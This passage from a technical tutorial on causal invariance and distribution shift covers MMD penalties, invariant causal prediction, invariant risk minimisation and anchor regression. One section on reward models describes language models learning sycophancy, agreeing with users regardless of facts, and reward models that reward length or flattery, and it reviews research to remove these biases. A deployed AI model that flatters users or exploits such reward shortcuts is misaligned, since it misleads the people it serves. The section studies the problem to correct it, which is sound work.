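The penalty is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between two distributions. It is the largest difference between a function's average under one distribution and its average under the other, among all functions in a chosen class. With a suitable class, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

There is no need to search through the functions one by one. With a measure of similarity between predictions, called a kernel, the squared MMD for two groups is

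average similarity within group 0 + average similarity within group 1 − 2 × average similarity between the groups.

The marginal penalty compares all the predictions for Z = 0 with all those for Z = 1. The conditional penalty makes this comparison separately for each label and adds up the results. Training requires recorded values of Z, or of a stand-in such as a star rating for sentiment, but the finished model takes only X as input.

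The two penalties generally conflict. Suppose Y and Z are each 0 or 1 with equal frequency, but are equal in only 30% of cases. A perfect classifier always predicts Y. It incurs no conditional penalty, because its prediction is the same for all cases with the same label. But it predicts 1 for 30% of the cases with Z = 1 and for 70% of those with Z = 0, so it incurs the marginal penalty.

In anti-causal data, that penalty can make a model worse in two ways. A model that ignores Z can equalise the rates 0.3 and 0.7 only by making its predictions unrelated to Y, so it is right half the time. A model that uses Z can do better by misclassifying some cases it could get right. Among 100 cases with Z = 1, it could predict 1 for all 30 with Y = 1 and for 20 of the 70 with Y = 0. Among 100 cases with Z = 0, it could predict 0 for all 30 with Y = 0 and for 20 of the 70 with Y = 1. It would then predict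 1 for half of each group and be right 80% of the time. However, changing Z would change some of its predictions, so the marginal penalty has encouraged the dependence it was meant to remove.

### Experiments with reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. In one test, they attached one of two meaningless endings to common words such as "the", depending on a random Z. The label Y was whether the review had a high star rating, so the data were anti-causal. They selected reviews so that Y and Z were equal in 30% of cases, as in the example above.

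The researchers had added the endings themselves, so they could swap them to create exact counterfactuals. Swapping changed the predicted label in 1.4% of reviews with the conditional penalty and in 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. A strong enough marginal penalty also made the predicted probabilities stable, but it greatly reduced accuracy.

They then used the actual sentiment of the reviews as the nuisance attribute, recorded as a high or low star rating. The causal task was to predict whether readers found a review helpful, and the anti-causal task was to predict whether the product had a "Clothing" tag. The stress test replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. In each task, the penalty that matched the causal direction made the predictions less sensitive to these changes. The marginal penalty made the anti-causal model more sensitive than ordinary training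 did, as the arithmetic above suggests it can.

The researchers also tested the same models on data with different associations between sentiment and the label. In the training data, the two matched in 30% of cases. As this share rose in the test data, ordinary models lost accuracy quickly, and the ordinary helpfulness model was worse than chance at 80%. Models with the matching penalty were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data but much more accurate after a large shift. The reviews were real, but the researchers created the shifts. In the helpfulness test, for example, they varied the number of votes that counted as "helpful" by star rating.

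Another test used an association already in the data. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the label records whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, so the direction is anti-causal. They often used words such as "not" in contradictions, and models learn to treat these words as evidence of contradiction. Each combination of a label and the presence or absence of negation forms a group. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst group and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty did not improve on ordinary training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label.

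### The gap between independence and invariance

A predictor can satisfy the right requirement and still not be counterfactually invariant, because the requirement only constrains the distribution of predictions in each group, not how each individual prediction would change. Suppose a model predicts a high rating for half the comedies and half the romances. These rates are equal even if changing a film's genre would always change its prediction.

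*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that this gap is general. For non-constant predictors with two possible outputs, no set of independences bounds how often the prediction stays the same when Z changes. The paper also proves that in almost all models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only variables that Z does not affect. If Z affects every variable, only a constant prediction is invariant. The free part of a text could therefore be empty, since genre could influence almost every choice of words. Small enough effects might not matter in practice, and the experiments with BERT suggest that the penalties reduce dependence on Z, but a predictor with a low penalty still needs a stress test.

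Even a fully invariant predictor is stable only against certain changes. Veitch and colleagues consider environments that share a causal graph and the same label frequencies, but differ in the distribution of the confounder or in how cases enter the dataset. In the anti-causal direction,

P(Y | free part) ∝ P(free part | Y) × P(Y).

Neither factor changes between these environments, so the best invariant predictor in training is also the best invariant predictor in all the others. If good films became rarer, P(Y) would change, and so would the correct prediction. In the causal direction, the guarantee requires a purely spurious association. With confounding, the effects of the free part and the confounder on the label must also be additive. If they interacted, the relationship between the free part and the label could differ between environments.

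The best invariant predictor does not always have the lowest worst-case risk. Suppose reviewers write "hilarious" in every review of a good comedy and nowhere else, and this word is the only evidence in the text. In every environment, the word then proves that the film is good. But the word is in the mixed part, because the same review would not contain it if the film were a romance. An invariant predictor must therefore ignore it and give every film the same prediction.

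Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant predictor is optimal in the worst case if the association is purely spurious and the data have *overlap*, meaning that each value of Z occurs with at least two different labels. Under these conditions, a predictor that gains accuracy by using Z in one environment loses accuracy in another where the association reverses. Without overlap, for example if every horror film were good, no selection of films could produce this reversal.

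The graphs also assume that only the paths described above connect Z to the free part. If a common cause affects both, the penalty removes more information than necessary.

### Reweighting with auxiliary labels

The conditional penalty is hard to estimate because each small batch of training data must be divided by both label and attribute. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem for anti-causal data by removing the association between Y and Z, then applying the marginal penalty. Their *auxiliary label* is a recorded value of Z, such as the background of a photograph, that is available only during training.

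Each training case receives the weight

P(y) P(z) / P(y, z).

In the example where Y and Z are equal in 30% of cases, the weight is 0.25 / 0.15 ≈ 1.67 for those cases and 0.25 / 0.35 ≈ 0.71 for the rest. After weighting, a perfect classifier predicts 1 for half the cases in each group, so it no longer incurs the marginal penalty.

Makar and colleagues argue that both the weights and the penalty are necessary. The penalty alone makes the model less accurate, for the reason given above. With only the weights, a model trained on unlimited data would learn to ignore Z, but in a finite sample the weights reduce the effective sample size, as they do in global balancing.

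The penalty also limits how much the error can rise in other environments. If the model's internal representation determines the label and the weighted MMD between the two groups is at most τ, the expected error in any environment is less than 2τ above the error in the balanced environment. The theory covers changes in the association between Y and Z, but not changes in how common each label is.

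Makar and colleagues show how the penalty can help linear models learn more from limited data. It restricts the coefficients along the direction in which changing Z moves the average input. This helps most when Z changes the input a lot, as when the background takes up most of a photograph. The penalty can help even if Y and Z are unrelated in training, and it does not exclude the best stable predictor.

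The penalty can also overfit, so that it is near zero on the training data but not on new data. To choose the settings, the researchers therefore measured the weighted MMD on held-out data and rejected every model for which it was significantly above zero. They then chose the most accurate remaining model.

They tested the method on a version of Waterbirds in which 90% of the training birds appeared on the matching background. The method did better than competing methods when this association changed, especially when the change was large. It also did better when the training data contained no association, as the linear theory predicts.

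A test on chest X-rays used patient sex as the nuisance attribute. The researchers removed many women without pneumonia from the training data, so that 90% of the remaining women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The table gives the AUC on data similar to the training data and on data where sex did not help predict pneumonia.

| Method | Same association as in training | No association |
|---|---|---|
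| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Reweighting only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Marginal penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Conditional penalty only | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Reweighting and marginal penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The combined method did best after the shift, but it did not completely remove the shortcut. In theory, a predictor that ignored sex would have the same AUC in both columns. Ordinary training's low score in the first column is odd, because relying on sex should have helped there. That score is an average of only five runs with a standard error of 0.06, so the networks may not have trained reliably.

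Other researchers kept the conditional requirement but looked for easier ways to enforce it. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) replaces it with a weaker condition, that the average of

f(X) × (Z − average Z among cases with the same label)

is zero. This is easy to calculate, but it detects only differences in the average prediction. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) proposes a measure that, under certain conditions, is zero only if the full conditional independence holds.

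### Why no single penalty suits every shift

An image can have several nuisance attributes, each with a different relation to the label. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, worked out the requirement for each relation. In their analysis, stable features are causes of the label in the causal direction and effects of it in the anti-causal direction. The table shows which penalty is valid if the distribution of these features is the same in all environments.

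| Relation between the label and the attribute | Example | Input causes label | Label causes input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | the hospital that supplied a tissue slide | either | either |
| The label affects the attribute | a background chosen to match the bird | conditional | conditional |
| Hidden common cause | demographic terms in toxic online comments | marginal | conditional |
| Selection | genre in a dataset of widely reviewed films | conditional | conditional |

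For selection in the causal direction, the stable features must fully determine the label, or the noise in the label must be independent of whatever drives the selection.

Kaur and colleagues use the causal-direction column to prove that no algorithm with one fixed independence requirement can work for every kind of shift. If a predictor violates an independence that the stable features satisfy, it must depend on the attribute, so its risk changes in some environment where the attribute relates differently to the label. But the stable features do not satisfy the same independence in every row. For example, conditional independence fails when there is a hidden common cause, and marginal independence fails when the label affects the attribute.

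The conditional requirement is valid in every row of the last column, so the impossibility does not apply there. Someone who knows that the label causes the input therefore does not need to know why the attribute is associated with the label, though they would need to know this if the input caused the label.

Their method, *Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization* (CACM), chooses the penalties in this way:

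1. The modeller states how each attribute relates to the label, or supplies a causal graph.
2. For each attribute, the method looks for a set of observed variables that d-separates it from the stable features. This set may be empty or include the label.
3. Training adds an MMD penalty for each independence found, comparing predictions between the values of the attribute within each group of cases that share the values of the separating variables.

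A statistical test can show whether an attribute is independent of the label, but telling the other three relations apart generally requires knowing how the data arose. If the stable features differ between environments, the comparison must also take place within each environment.

The experiments used handwritten digits, toys and birds. Colour, lighting and background were associated with the label, while rotation, viewing angle and weather varied independently of it. The table gives accuracy in per cent (worst-group accuracy for the birds). The middle column shows the best of 14 alternatives to ordinary training.

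| Test | Ordinary training | Best alternative | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour | 30.9 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| Digits, colour and rotation | 25.2 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| Toys, lighting | 65.5 | 66.7 | 85.4 |
| Toys, lighting and viewing angle | 64.0 | 64.2 | 69.6 |
| Birds, background | 66.0 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Birds, background and weather | 37.0 | 64.7 | 70.5 |

CACM had almost no advantage when only rotation or viewing angle varied. On digits with both attributes, it beat the alternatives but did only slightly better than guessing between the two labels.

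CACM owed part of its advantage to the colour and lighting labels, which no other method received. The bird test with background alone is a fairer comparison, because all the methods had the same information. The researchers also chose each method's settings using data from the test distribution, which a modeller would not have before deployment.

The clearest evidence for matching the penalty to the graph comes from the test on toys with different lighting. Accuracy was 72.7% with the marginal penalty, 79.7% with the conditional one, and 85.4% when the comparison was also made within each environment. The graph predicts this last improvement because the environments contained different toys. Increasing the weight of a penalty that ignored the label reduced accuracy to below 40%, while increasing the weight of the correct penalty hardly changed it. In the test with two attributes, swapping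 the roles of lighting and viewing angle reduced accuracy from 69.6% to 65.1%.

### Reward models that ignore length or flattery

Since 2025, researchers have applied these ideas to training language models. Developers often collect pairs of responses and ask people which they prefer. They use these preferences to train a *reward model*, which gives each response a score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. If people tend to prefer longer responses, the reward model may learn to reward length itself.

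Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, train the reward model with an MMD penalty. To handle length, they sort responses into bins by length and penalize differences in the distribution of scores between every pair of bins. People judge a response after reading it, so the input causes the label, and the paper's causal graph implies the marginal requirement. They also test a conditional version, which compares the bins separately within preferred responses and within rejected ones.

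One test concerned *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. In each training pair, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response with 80% probability and otherwise to the rejected one. After training with an ordinary reward model, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses for 92.7% of test prompts. The marginal penalty reduced this share to 62.6% and the conditional penalty to 19.8%.

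This fits the way they made the data, although it seems to contradict their graph. They used the preference label to decide where to add the phrase, so the label affected the attribute. The table above gives the conditional penalty for that case. A perfect reward model would also have violated the marginal requirement, because 80% of the responses with the phrase were preferred.

Results on other biases were mixed. In one test, models classified reviews as positive or negative after training on data where all the positive reviews mentioned a certain topic. On Yelp reviews with price as the topic, the conditional penalty reduced a measure of bias from 18.9 to 0.5 and raised accuracy on reviews that mentioned price from 71% to 99%. On film reviews with music as the topic, it reduced bias from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy fell from 74% to 56%. On the same film reviews, the marginal penalty reduced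 bias only to 9.5 but raised accuracy to 88%. Theory gives no clear reason to prefer either penalty in this test, because every review came with one correct and one incorrect answer, so the topic was equally common among preferred and rejected answers.

For length, both penalties led to higher win rates against a baseline model than subtracting points for long responses. But a longer response may contain a useful explanation, just as an enthusiastic reviewer may write a more detailed and more helpful review. A reward model that must give all lengths the same distribution of scores can lose this information.

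These methods require the developer to name the bias in advance. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* makes the label easier to supply.

The 2025 paper records only whether the preferred response is longer or shorter than the rejected one, instead of predicting the exact word count from the model's internal representation. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts selected neurons in a finished reward model. It uses validation data to choose how many neurons to change for each of five known biases.

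Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid having to specify the bias. They split the model's internal representation into two parts and calculate the reward from only one. They train an adversary to predict human preferences from the other part, and train the model to remove the information that makes this possible. They report better accuracy and less sensitivity to length and flattery. But if length predicts preferences in the training data, this objective does nothing to keep length out of the part that determines the reward. The impossibility result of Lin and colleagues also applies here, so the method's success must depend on a further assumption about which features are spurious.

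Another option is to create the missing counterfactuals. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) generates pairs of answers that differ mainly in one relevant quality. It also matches pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. A reward model that gives higher scores to bullet points, for example, then learns not to do so when the content is irrelevant.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) used about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender of a person. They began with a small language model trained on conversations that never mentioned people. Ordinary reinforcement learning made its responses more helpful but also made their quality depend more on race and gender. This was partly because the reward model tended to give the same response a higher score if the prompt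 described a white or male person.

The usual training method compares responses only with others to the same prompt, so it cannot correct a difference between two prompts. Demir and colleagues tried four remedies. The best one takes the responses to the male version of a prompt, changes the gendered words, and scores them under the female version. It then penalises the squared difference between the average score of these responses and that of the responses written for the female version, and does the same with the two versions swapped. Scoring both sets under one prompt cancels any constant advantage that the reward model gives to that prompt.

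This method received the highest ratings for consistency in open-ended responses, and it improved helpfulness about as much as ordinary reinforcement learning did. But all four remedies only slowed the growth of bias. A stricter remedy made the model's next-word probabilities similar under both prompts. It did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but much worse on open-ended responses, so passing a simple stress test did not guarantee equal treatment in longer answers.

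Some questions, including some medical ones, need different answers for different people. Demir and colleagues therefore labelled each pair according to whether the responses should be the same, should differ, or could do either. When they trained on a mixture and applied the penalty only to pairs that needed the same response, the responses that should differ did not get worse. They acknowledge that these labels involve contestable judgements about when race or gender is relevant.

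## Comparison with learning from several environments

A modeller with records from several hospitals can look for stable associations without a causal graph by keeping only those that are the same in every hospital. The main weakness of this approach is that it can detect only shifts that occur in the training data.

### Testing every set of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced *invariant causal prediction* (ICP). It assumes that the target is a function of its direct causes and independent noise, and that this function and the distribution of the noise are the same in every environment. The features may change in any other way, and nobody needs to know which of them changed or why. The method has three steps:

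1. For every set of features, test whether the distribution of the target given those features is the same in all environments.
2. Discard the sets that fail.
3. Return the features that belong to every remaining set.

In the earlier binary example, suppose X₁ causes the label and the dataset records each row's environment. With enough data, {X₁} passes the test and every set that contains X₂ fails, because X₂ matches the label more often in one environment than in the other. The empty set also passes, because half the labels are 1 in each environment. No feature belongs to both passing sets, so ICP returns no features. Now suppose there were a third environment where X₁ = 1 in 80% of cases. Because the label equals X₁ 75% of the time, the share of labels equal to 1 there would be 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65%. The empty set would then fail, and ICP would return X₁.

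This caution makes the method's guarantee possible. If the test wrongly rejects a stable set at most 5% of the time, then with a probability of at least 95% every feature that ICP returns is a direct cause of the target. This is because ICP returns only the features common to all passing sets, and those features must all be true causes whenever the true set of causes passes the test. The guarantee therefore holds however many sets the method tests.

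Finding all the causes requires enough variety. With a single environment the empty set always passes, so ICP finds nothing. For linear models with normally distributed noise, Peters and colleagues prove that separate interventions on every feature are enough. So are just two environments, if the noise in all the features changes at once. The modeller can also split one dataset into environments by a recorded variable that is not an effect of the target, such as the year of admission. (Inferring the environments from the pooled data alone is impossible in general, as explained earlier.)

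Hidden common causes of the target and its causes violate the main assumption. In the tar example, no feature set is stable, so with enough data every set would be rejected. Peters and colleagues describe an extension for linear effects that allows such hidden variables, as long as the environment is unrelated to them and affects the target only through the features. It tests whether some choice of coefficients gives errors with the same distribution in every environment. Ordinary regression cannot find these coefficients, so finding them is much harder.

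*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) uses a similar search to make accurate predictions, without needing to identify causes. Its method therefore picks the set with the lowest error on validation data among those that pass, which in the binary example would be {X₁}. The chosen set can also include effects of the target whose mechanisms did not vary.

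The method assumes that the target's distribution given the chosen features is the same in every training environment and in deployment. Only the part about the training environments can be tested. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that no useful guarantee is possible without an assumption about deployment. They prove that if both parts hold and the relationship is linear, the predictor has the lowest worst-case squared error over all environments where the assumption holds.

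If all the training environments are identical, ICP selects no features and causal transfer learning selects all of them. A weak test has the same effect, because a set of features passes unless the test finds a difference between environments. This probably explains why causal transfer learning often kept every feature in the earlier simulation with ten environments.

### Learning a representation

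Searching through feature sets makes little sense for images, where the features are pixels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed to learn the stable features instead. In *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), a function Φ turns the input into a representation, and a predictor w maps the representation to the target. With Rₑ as the expected error in environment e, the objective is

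min over Φ, w of Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w must also minimise Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) in each environment separately.

If the best predictor from Φ differs between environments, Φ contains something unstable.

One of their examples has a cause X₁ and an effect X₂ of the target:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²,

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²,

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

The environments differ in σ². A regression on both features gives X₁ the coefficient 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the coefficient σ²/(σ² + 1), so both depend on the environment. A regression on X₁ alone always gives a coefficient of 1. ICP would reject even {X₁} here, because the variance of the target's noise differs between environments. IRM allows this change because it requires only that the average target for given values of its causes stays the same.

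The full objective is hard to optimise because each environment adds a separate optimisation problem. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ make the prediction itself and minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)²].

Here w is a single number that rescales the predictions. The slope is zero if making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the error in that environment.

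For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that stability in the training environments extends to all other environments if the training environments are sufficiently many and varied. The noise in the target must be independent of the stable features, but hidden variables may link the noise to the unstable features. With d inputs and a representation of rank r (the number of independent dimensions it keeps), the theorem requires about d − r + d/r environments. With 100 inputs and a rank of 50, that is about 52 environments. Two environments were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models.

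### How invariant risk minimisation fails

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical version can fail where the full one succeeds. Their example reduces the coloured digits to two features, shape and colour. Shape disagrees with the label in 10% of cases in every environment. Colour disagrees with it in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training environments and 90% in the test environment. The labels are −1 and 1, and the table shows half the mean squared error with unlimited data.

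| Method | Training, 20% | Training, 25% | Test, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the rescaling condition | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The predictor in the last row gives about 0.96 when shape and colour both point to the label 1, and about 0.29 when only shape does. Its slope is zero in both training environments although it relies on colour, and it has a lower training error than the stable predictor. Adding environments that differ only in the strength of the colour association would not help, because this predictor's slope is zero at every strength. Kamath and colleagues also found that IRM is very sensitive to sampling, since a predictor that is stable with unlimited data may look unstable in a finite sample.

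Even the full IRM objective can fail with too few environments. For linear mixtures of stable and unstable features, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that IRM finds the best stable predictor if there are more environments than unstable features, and otherwise relies on unstable features.

Suppose that two style features of an X-ray average 2 and 1 in pneumonia patients at one hospital and 1 and 2 at another. In healthy patients the averages have the opposite signs, and the spread around them is the same everywhere. The sum of the features averages 3 in pneumonia patients at both hospitals, so it looks stable. At a new hospital where the features average −1 and −2 in pneumonia patients, the sum would average −3 in those patients and 3 in healthy ones, the reverse of the first two hospitals. Training data from a third hospital, with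 averages of 1 and 1 in pneumonia patients, would show that the sum is not stable, because it would average 2 there. No other combination of the two features would look stable at all three training hospitals.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that nearly minimises the practical objective. It behaves like the best stable predictor on the training data, but like an ordinarily trained predictor on data far from the training data. If the unstable associations reverse in that distant data, its accuracy is close to zero.

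Finding the stable features is also not always enough. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves that an image classifier using only these features is optimal in a new environment if they take only values that occurred in training. This guarantee does not cover a detector trained on adult lungs and used on children, whose lungs may have feature values that did not occur in training.

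### Anchor regression

*Anchor regression* (2018) protects a linear model against shifts of limited size and does not require any association to be exactly stable. Each environment may add a constant to any of the variables, including the target and hidden variables. The method minimises

variance of the errors within environments + γ × mean square of the environments' average errors.

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ protects against shifts in the same directions as those in the training data but up to √γ times as large.

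Suppose the target has mean 0 and variance 1, and the only feature is a measurement equal to the target plus noise of variance 1. One training hospital's instrument reads 1 too high and the other's reads 1 too low. If the model predicts b times the measurement, its mean squared error at a hospital with calibration error s is

(1 − b)² + b² + b²s².

Least squares gives b = 1/3. Anchor regression with γ = 9 gives b = 1/11, which is the best choice if calibration errors can be as large as 3.

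| Calibration error | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 11.67 | 1.66 |

Always predicting the mean gives an error of 1. Anchor regression is therefore better than predicting the mean up to a calibration error of 3, and worse at 10. Increasing γ would not help against a shift in another direction, such as a fault in an instrument that worked equally well at both training hospitals.

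### From early benchmarks to recent methods

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a common benchmark, and found in tests on images that no algorithm beat ordinary training by a significant margin under equal conditions. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) similarly reports an average accuracy over six datasets of 70.9% for ordinary training and 70.6% for IRM. On coloured digits, the task that Arjovsky and colleagues designed for IRM, accuracy was 51.5% for ordinary training and 52.0% for IRM.

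IRM did much better on coloured digits in the tests by Lin and colleagues described earlier. Part of the difference may come from choosing settings by accuracy in the training environments, which favours models that use colour. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) points out that averages can also hide the benefit of a method meant to prevent large failures, and that benchmark datasets with only four or six environments have too few for a meaningful comparison of the worst results.

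Several methods from 2025 and 2026 return to the search for stable features in tables of data, where guarantees are easier to prove. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, replace ICP's pass-or-fail tests with a probability for each feature set S:

P(S | data) ∝ P(S) × product over all cases of g(y | x_S) / pₑ(y | x_S).

Here x_S stands for the values of the features in S, g is a model fitted to the pooled data, and pₑ is a model fitted to environment e alone. If S is stable, g and pₑ give similar results and the ratio is close to 1. If S is not stable, g fits worse than pₑ and the evidence against S accumulates with each case.

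In the binary example, the label's uncertainty given X₂ is about 0.014 bits higher in the pooled data than within the environments. After 100 cases, {X₁} would typically be only about 2.7 times as likely as {X₂}, but after 1,000 cases it would be about 20,000 times as likely. However, the data cannot be used to choose between {X₁} and the empty set, because both are stable. The proof that the method finds the right set assumes that only one stable set exists.

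The exact calculation requires checking 2ᵖ sets for p features. An approximate version handled 6,169 genes at once and predicted more accurately than the alternatives, which first had to reduce the number of genes. Wu and colleagues also point out that ICP often selects no features, because it keeps only those common to all passing sets.

In *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026) make the exact search faster for linear models. They call a set stable if its regression coefficients and mean squared error are the same in every environment. Their optimisation method can rule out many sets without examining each one, and reports how far its best solution could be from the optimum.

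The method tests whether a feature is a cause by looking for the most stable set of features that excludes it. If even that set is clearly unstable, the feature must be a cause. In experiments with simulated data and a controlled physical system, this test found more causes than ICP while limiting false discoveries. The method needs varied environments to find every cause, and its main version assumes that the features and the target have no hidden common causes. Zhang and colleagues also note that IRM does not generally recover the causes even in linear models, so the early criticism still applies.

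*Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) goes further and identifies the whole causal graph, including nonlinear effects, from one base environment and two others. The functions that generate the variables must be the same in all three, while the noise distributions differ. The method compares how the probability density changes between environments, which cancels what they have in common. If X₁ causes X₂, this yields a quantity for X₂ that depends only on the noise in X₂ and is therefore independent of X₁. The corresponding quantity for X₁ depends on both noise terms and is not independent of X₂, so independence tests reveal the causal direction.

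A modeller could use the resulting graph for graph surgery, but the method assumes that there are no loops, hidden common causes or selection, and that the noise terms can be recovered from the observed variables. Every noise term must also change, including the target's, which ICP requires to stay the same. The functions must stay fixed, and a hospital that adopted a new prescribing rule would generally violate this assumption. So far Montagna and Locatello have tested the method only on synthetic data.

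### Two ways to miss a shift

Subbaswamy and Saria use a hypothetical version of the pneumonia detector to explain what a comparison of hospitals can miss. The training hospitals use different X-ray equipment but follow the same departmental protocol for whether to take images from front to back or back to front. A method that compares these hospitals can learn to ignore signs of the equipment, but the comparison does not show that it should also ignore the direction of the image. The developers may not realise that the model will fail at a hospital with another protocol.

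Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose half the images at each hospital show pneumonia, and each image has three yes-or-no features that are independent given the diagnosis. The table shows how often each feature matches the diagnosis.

| Feature | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow on the lung | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Equipment mark | 90% | 70% | 50% |
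| Front-to-back view | 90% | 90% | 50% |

Hospitals A and B take most images of pneumonia patients from front to back because these patients are often in bed. Hospital C takes every image from back to front.

Comparing A and B rules out every feature set that contains the equipment mark. Among the sets that pass, the one with the shadow and the view has the lowest error, so causal transfer learning would choose it. At C, the resulting model would classify every patient as healthy. It would give a patient with a shadow on the lung a 31% probability of pneumonia, although the true probability at C is 80%. Data from more hospitals with the same protocol would not correct this. ICP would return no features, because the empty set also passes the test.

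A causal graph can miss a shift that data from several environments would reveal. Suppose a modeller at hospital A declares the imaging protocol mutable but overlooks the equipment. The model can then use both the shadow and the equipment mark, and it relies mainly on the mark. Data from hospital B would have revealed the mistake, because the mark matches the diagnosis much less often there.

| Method | Features used | Accuracy at A | Accuracy at B | Accuracy at C |
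|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | All three | 95% | 90% | 65% |
| Comparison of A and B | Shadow, view | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Graph with only the protocol mutable | Shadow, mark | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Comparison and graph together | Shadow | 80% | 80% | 80% |

At hospital C, both partly protected models do worse than ordinary training. Removing one unstable feature made them rely more on the other.

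### Discovering shifts or declaring them

The table below compares the main methods. "Several" datasets means at least two environments, with a record of which case came from which.

| Method | Prior knowledge | Datasets needed | Shifts covered | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | The target's mechanism is fixed | Several | Any change in the features that leaves the target's mechanism alone | A limited chance of returning a non-cause | Returns no features |
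| Causal transfer learning | Some feature set is stable, including in deployment | Several | Changes that keep the chosen set stable | Lowest worst-case squared error over those changes | Keeps a feature that did not vary in training |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Some representation is stable | In linear models, more than the number of unstable features | Changes that keep the representation stable | Only for linear models with varied environments | The practical penalty accepts an unstable predictor |
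| Anchor regression | Linear effects and a limit on the size of shifts | Several | Larger shifts in directions seen in training | Lowest worst-case squared error up to the limit | A shift in a new direction |
| Stable feature sets and graph surgery | Full graph and mutable variables | One | Any change in the declared mechanisms | The prediction does not depend on those mechanisms | An undeclared shift or a missing arrow |
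| I-SPEC | Which shifts to guard against | Usually several | Any change in the declared mechanisms | Stable in every graph that fits the independence tests | Errors in the learned graph |

The best argument for discovering shifts from data is that a modeller can declare only the changes they think of, and one dataset often cannot show that any are missing. Data from a second hospital can reveal a difference that nobody suspected. Peters and colleagues stress that their method works even if nobody knows how the environments differ. Comparing environments is also possible with images and text, where a graph over the inputs is impractical.

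The best argument for declaring shifts is that the future can differ from every past environment. In the pneumonia project, using the model to decide whom to admit to hospital could itself have changed the admission policy, and data from before the model was introduced could not have included that change. Methods that compare environments also make an assumption about the future, which is that whatever was stable in training will remain stable. This assumption is easy to overlook, whereas a doctor or engineer can criticise a list of mutable variables before the model goes into use. Declaring shifts also lets the modeller choose which ones to guard against, and in the intensive-care study this gave more accurate predictions than guarding against every detected shift.

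A modeller who has only one dataset, and no recorded variable that could divide it into environments, has to declare the shifts. If there are several datasets but no usable graph, comparing the datasets is the natural choice. The modeller should then list the conditions that were the same in all the training environments, because the comparison provides no evidence that predictions will stay stable if those conditions change.

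A modeller with several datasets and some causal knowledge should use both. One way is to list the mutable variables, use the graph to choose features, and then check whether the target has the same distribution given those features in every dataset. A clear difference means that the graph or the list is wrong. Even if the datasets agree, the graph is the only protection against declared shifts that none of them contains.

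Causal knowledge can also guide the choice of new data. If the developers of the X-ray model suspect that protocols vary, data from one hospital with a different protocol would be more useful than data from ten more hospitals with the same protocol.

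## What stability costs and when it pays

A stable predictor ignores some associations in the training data. As long as those associations don't change, it is usually less accurate than a model that uses them. Whether the protection is worth the lost accuracy depends mainly on how much the new environment differs from the training data.

### The trade-off in linear models

In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, Subbaswamy and colleagues measure the loss by comparing a stable predictor with the best possible predictor for each environment. The best predictor uses every feature, with weights that are right for that environment but that nobody could know in advance. They call the difference in error *regret*.

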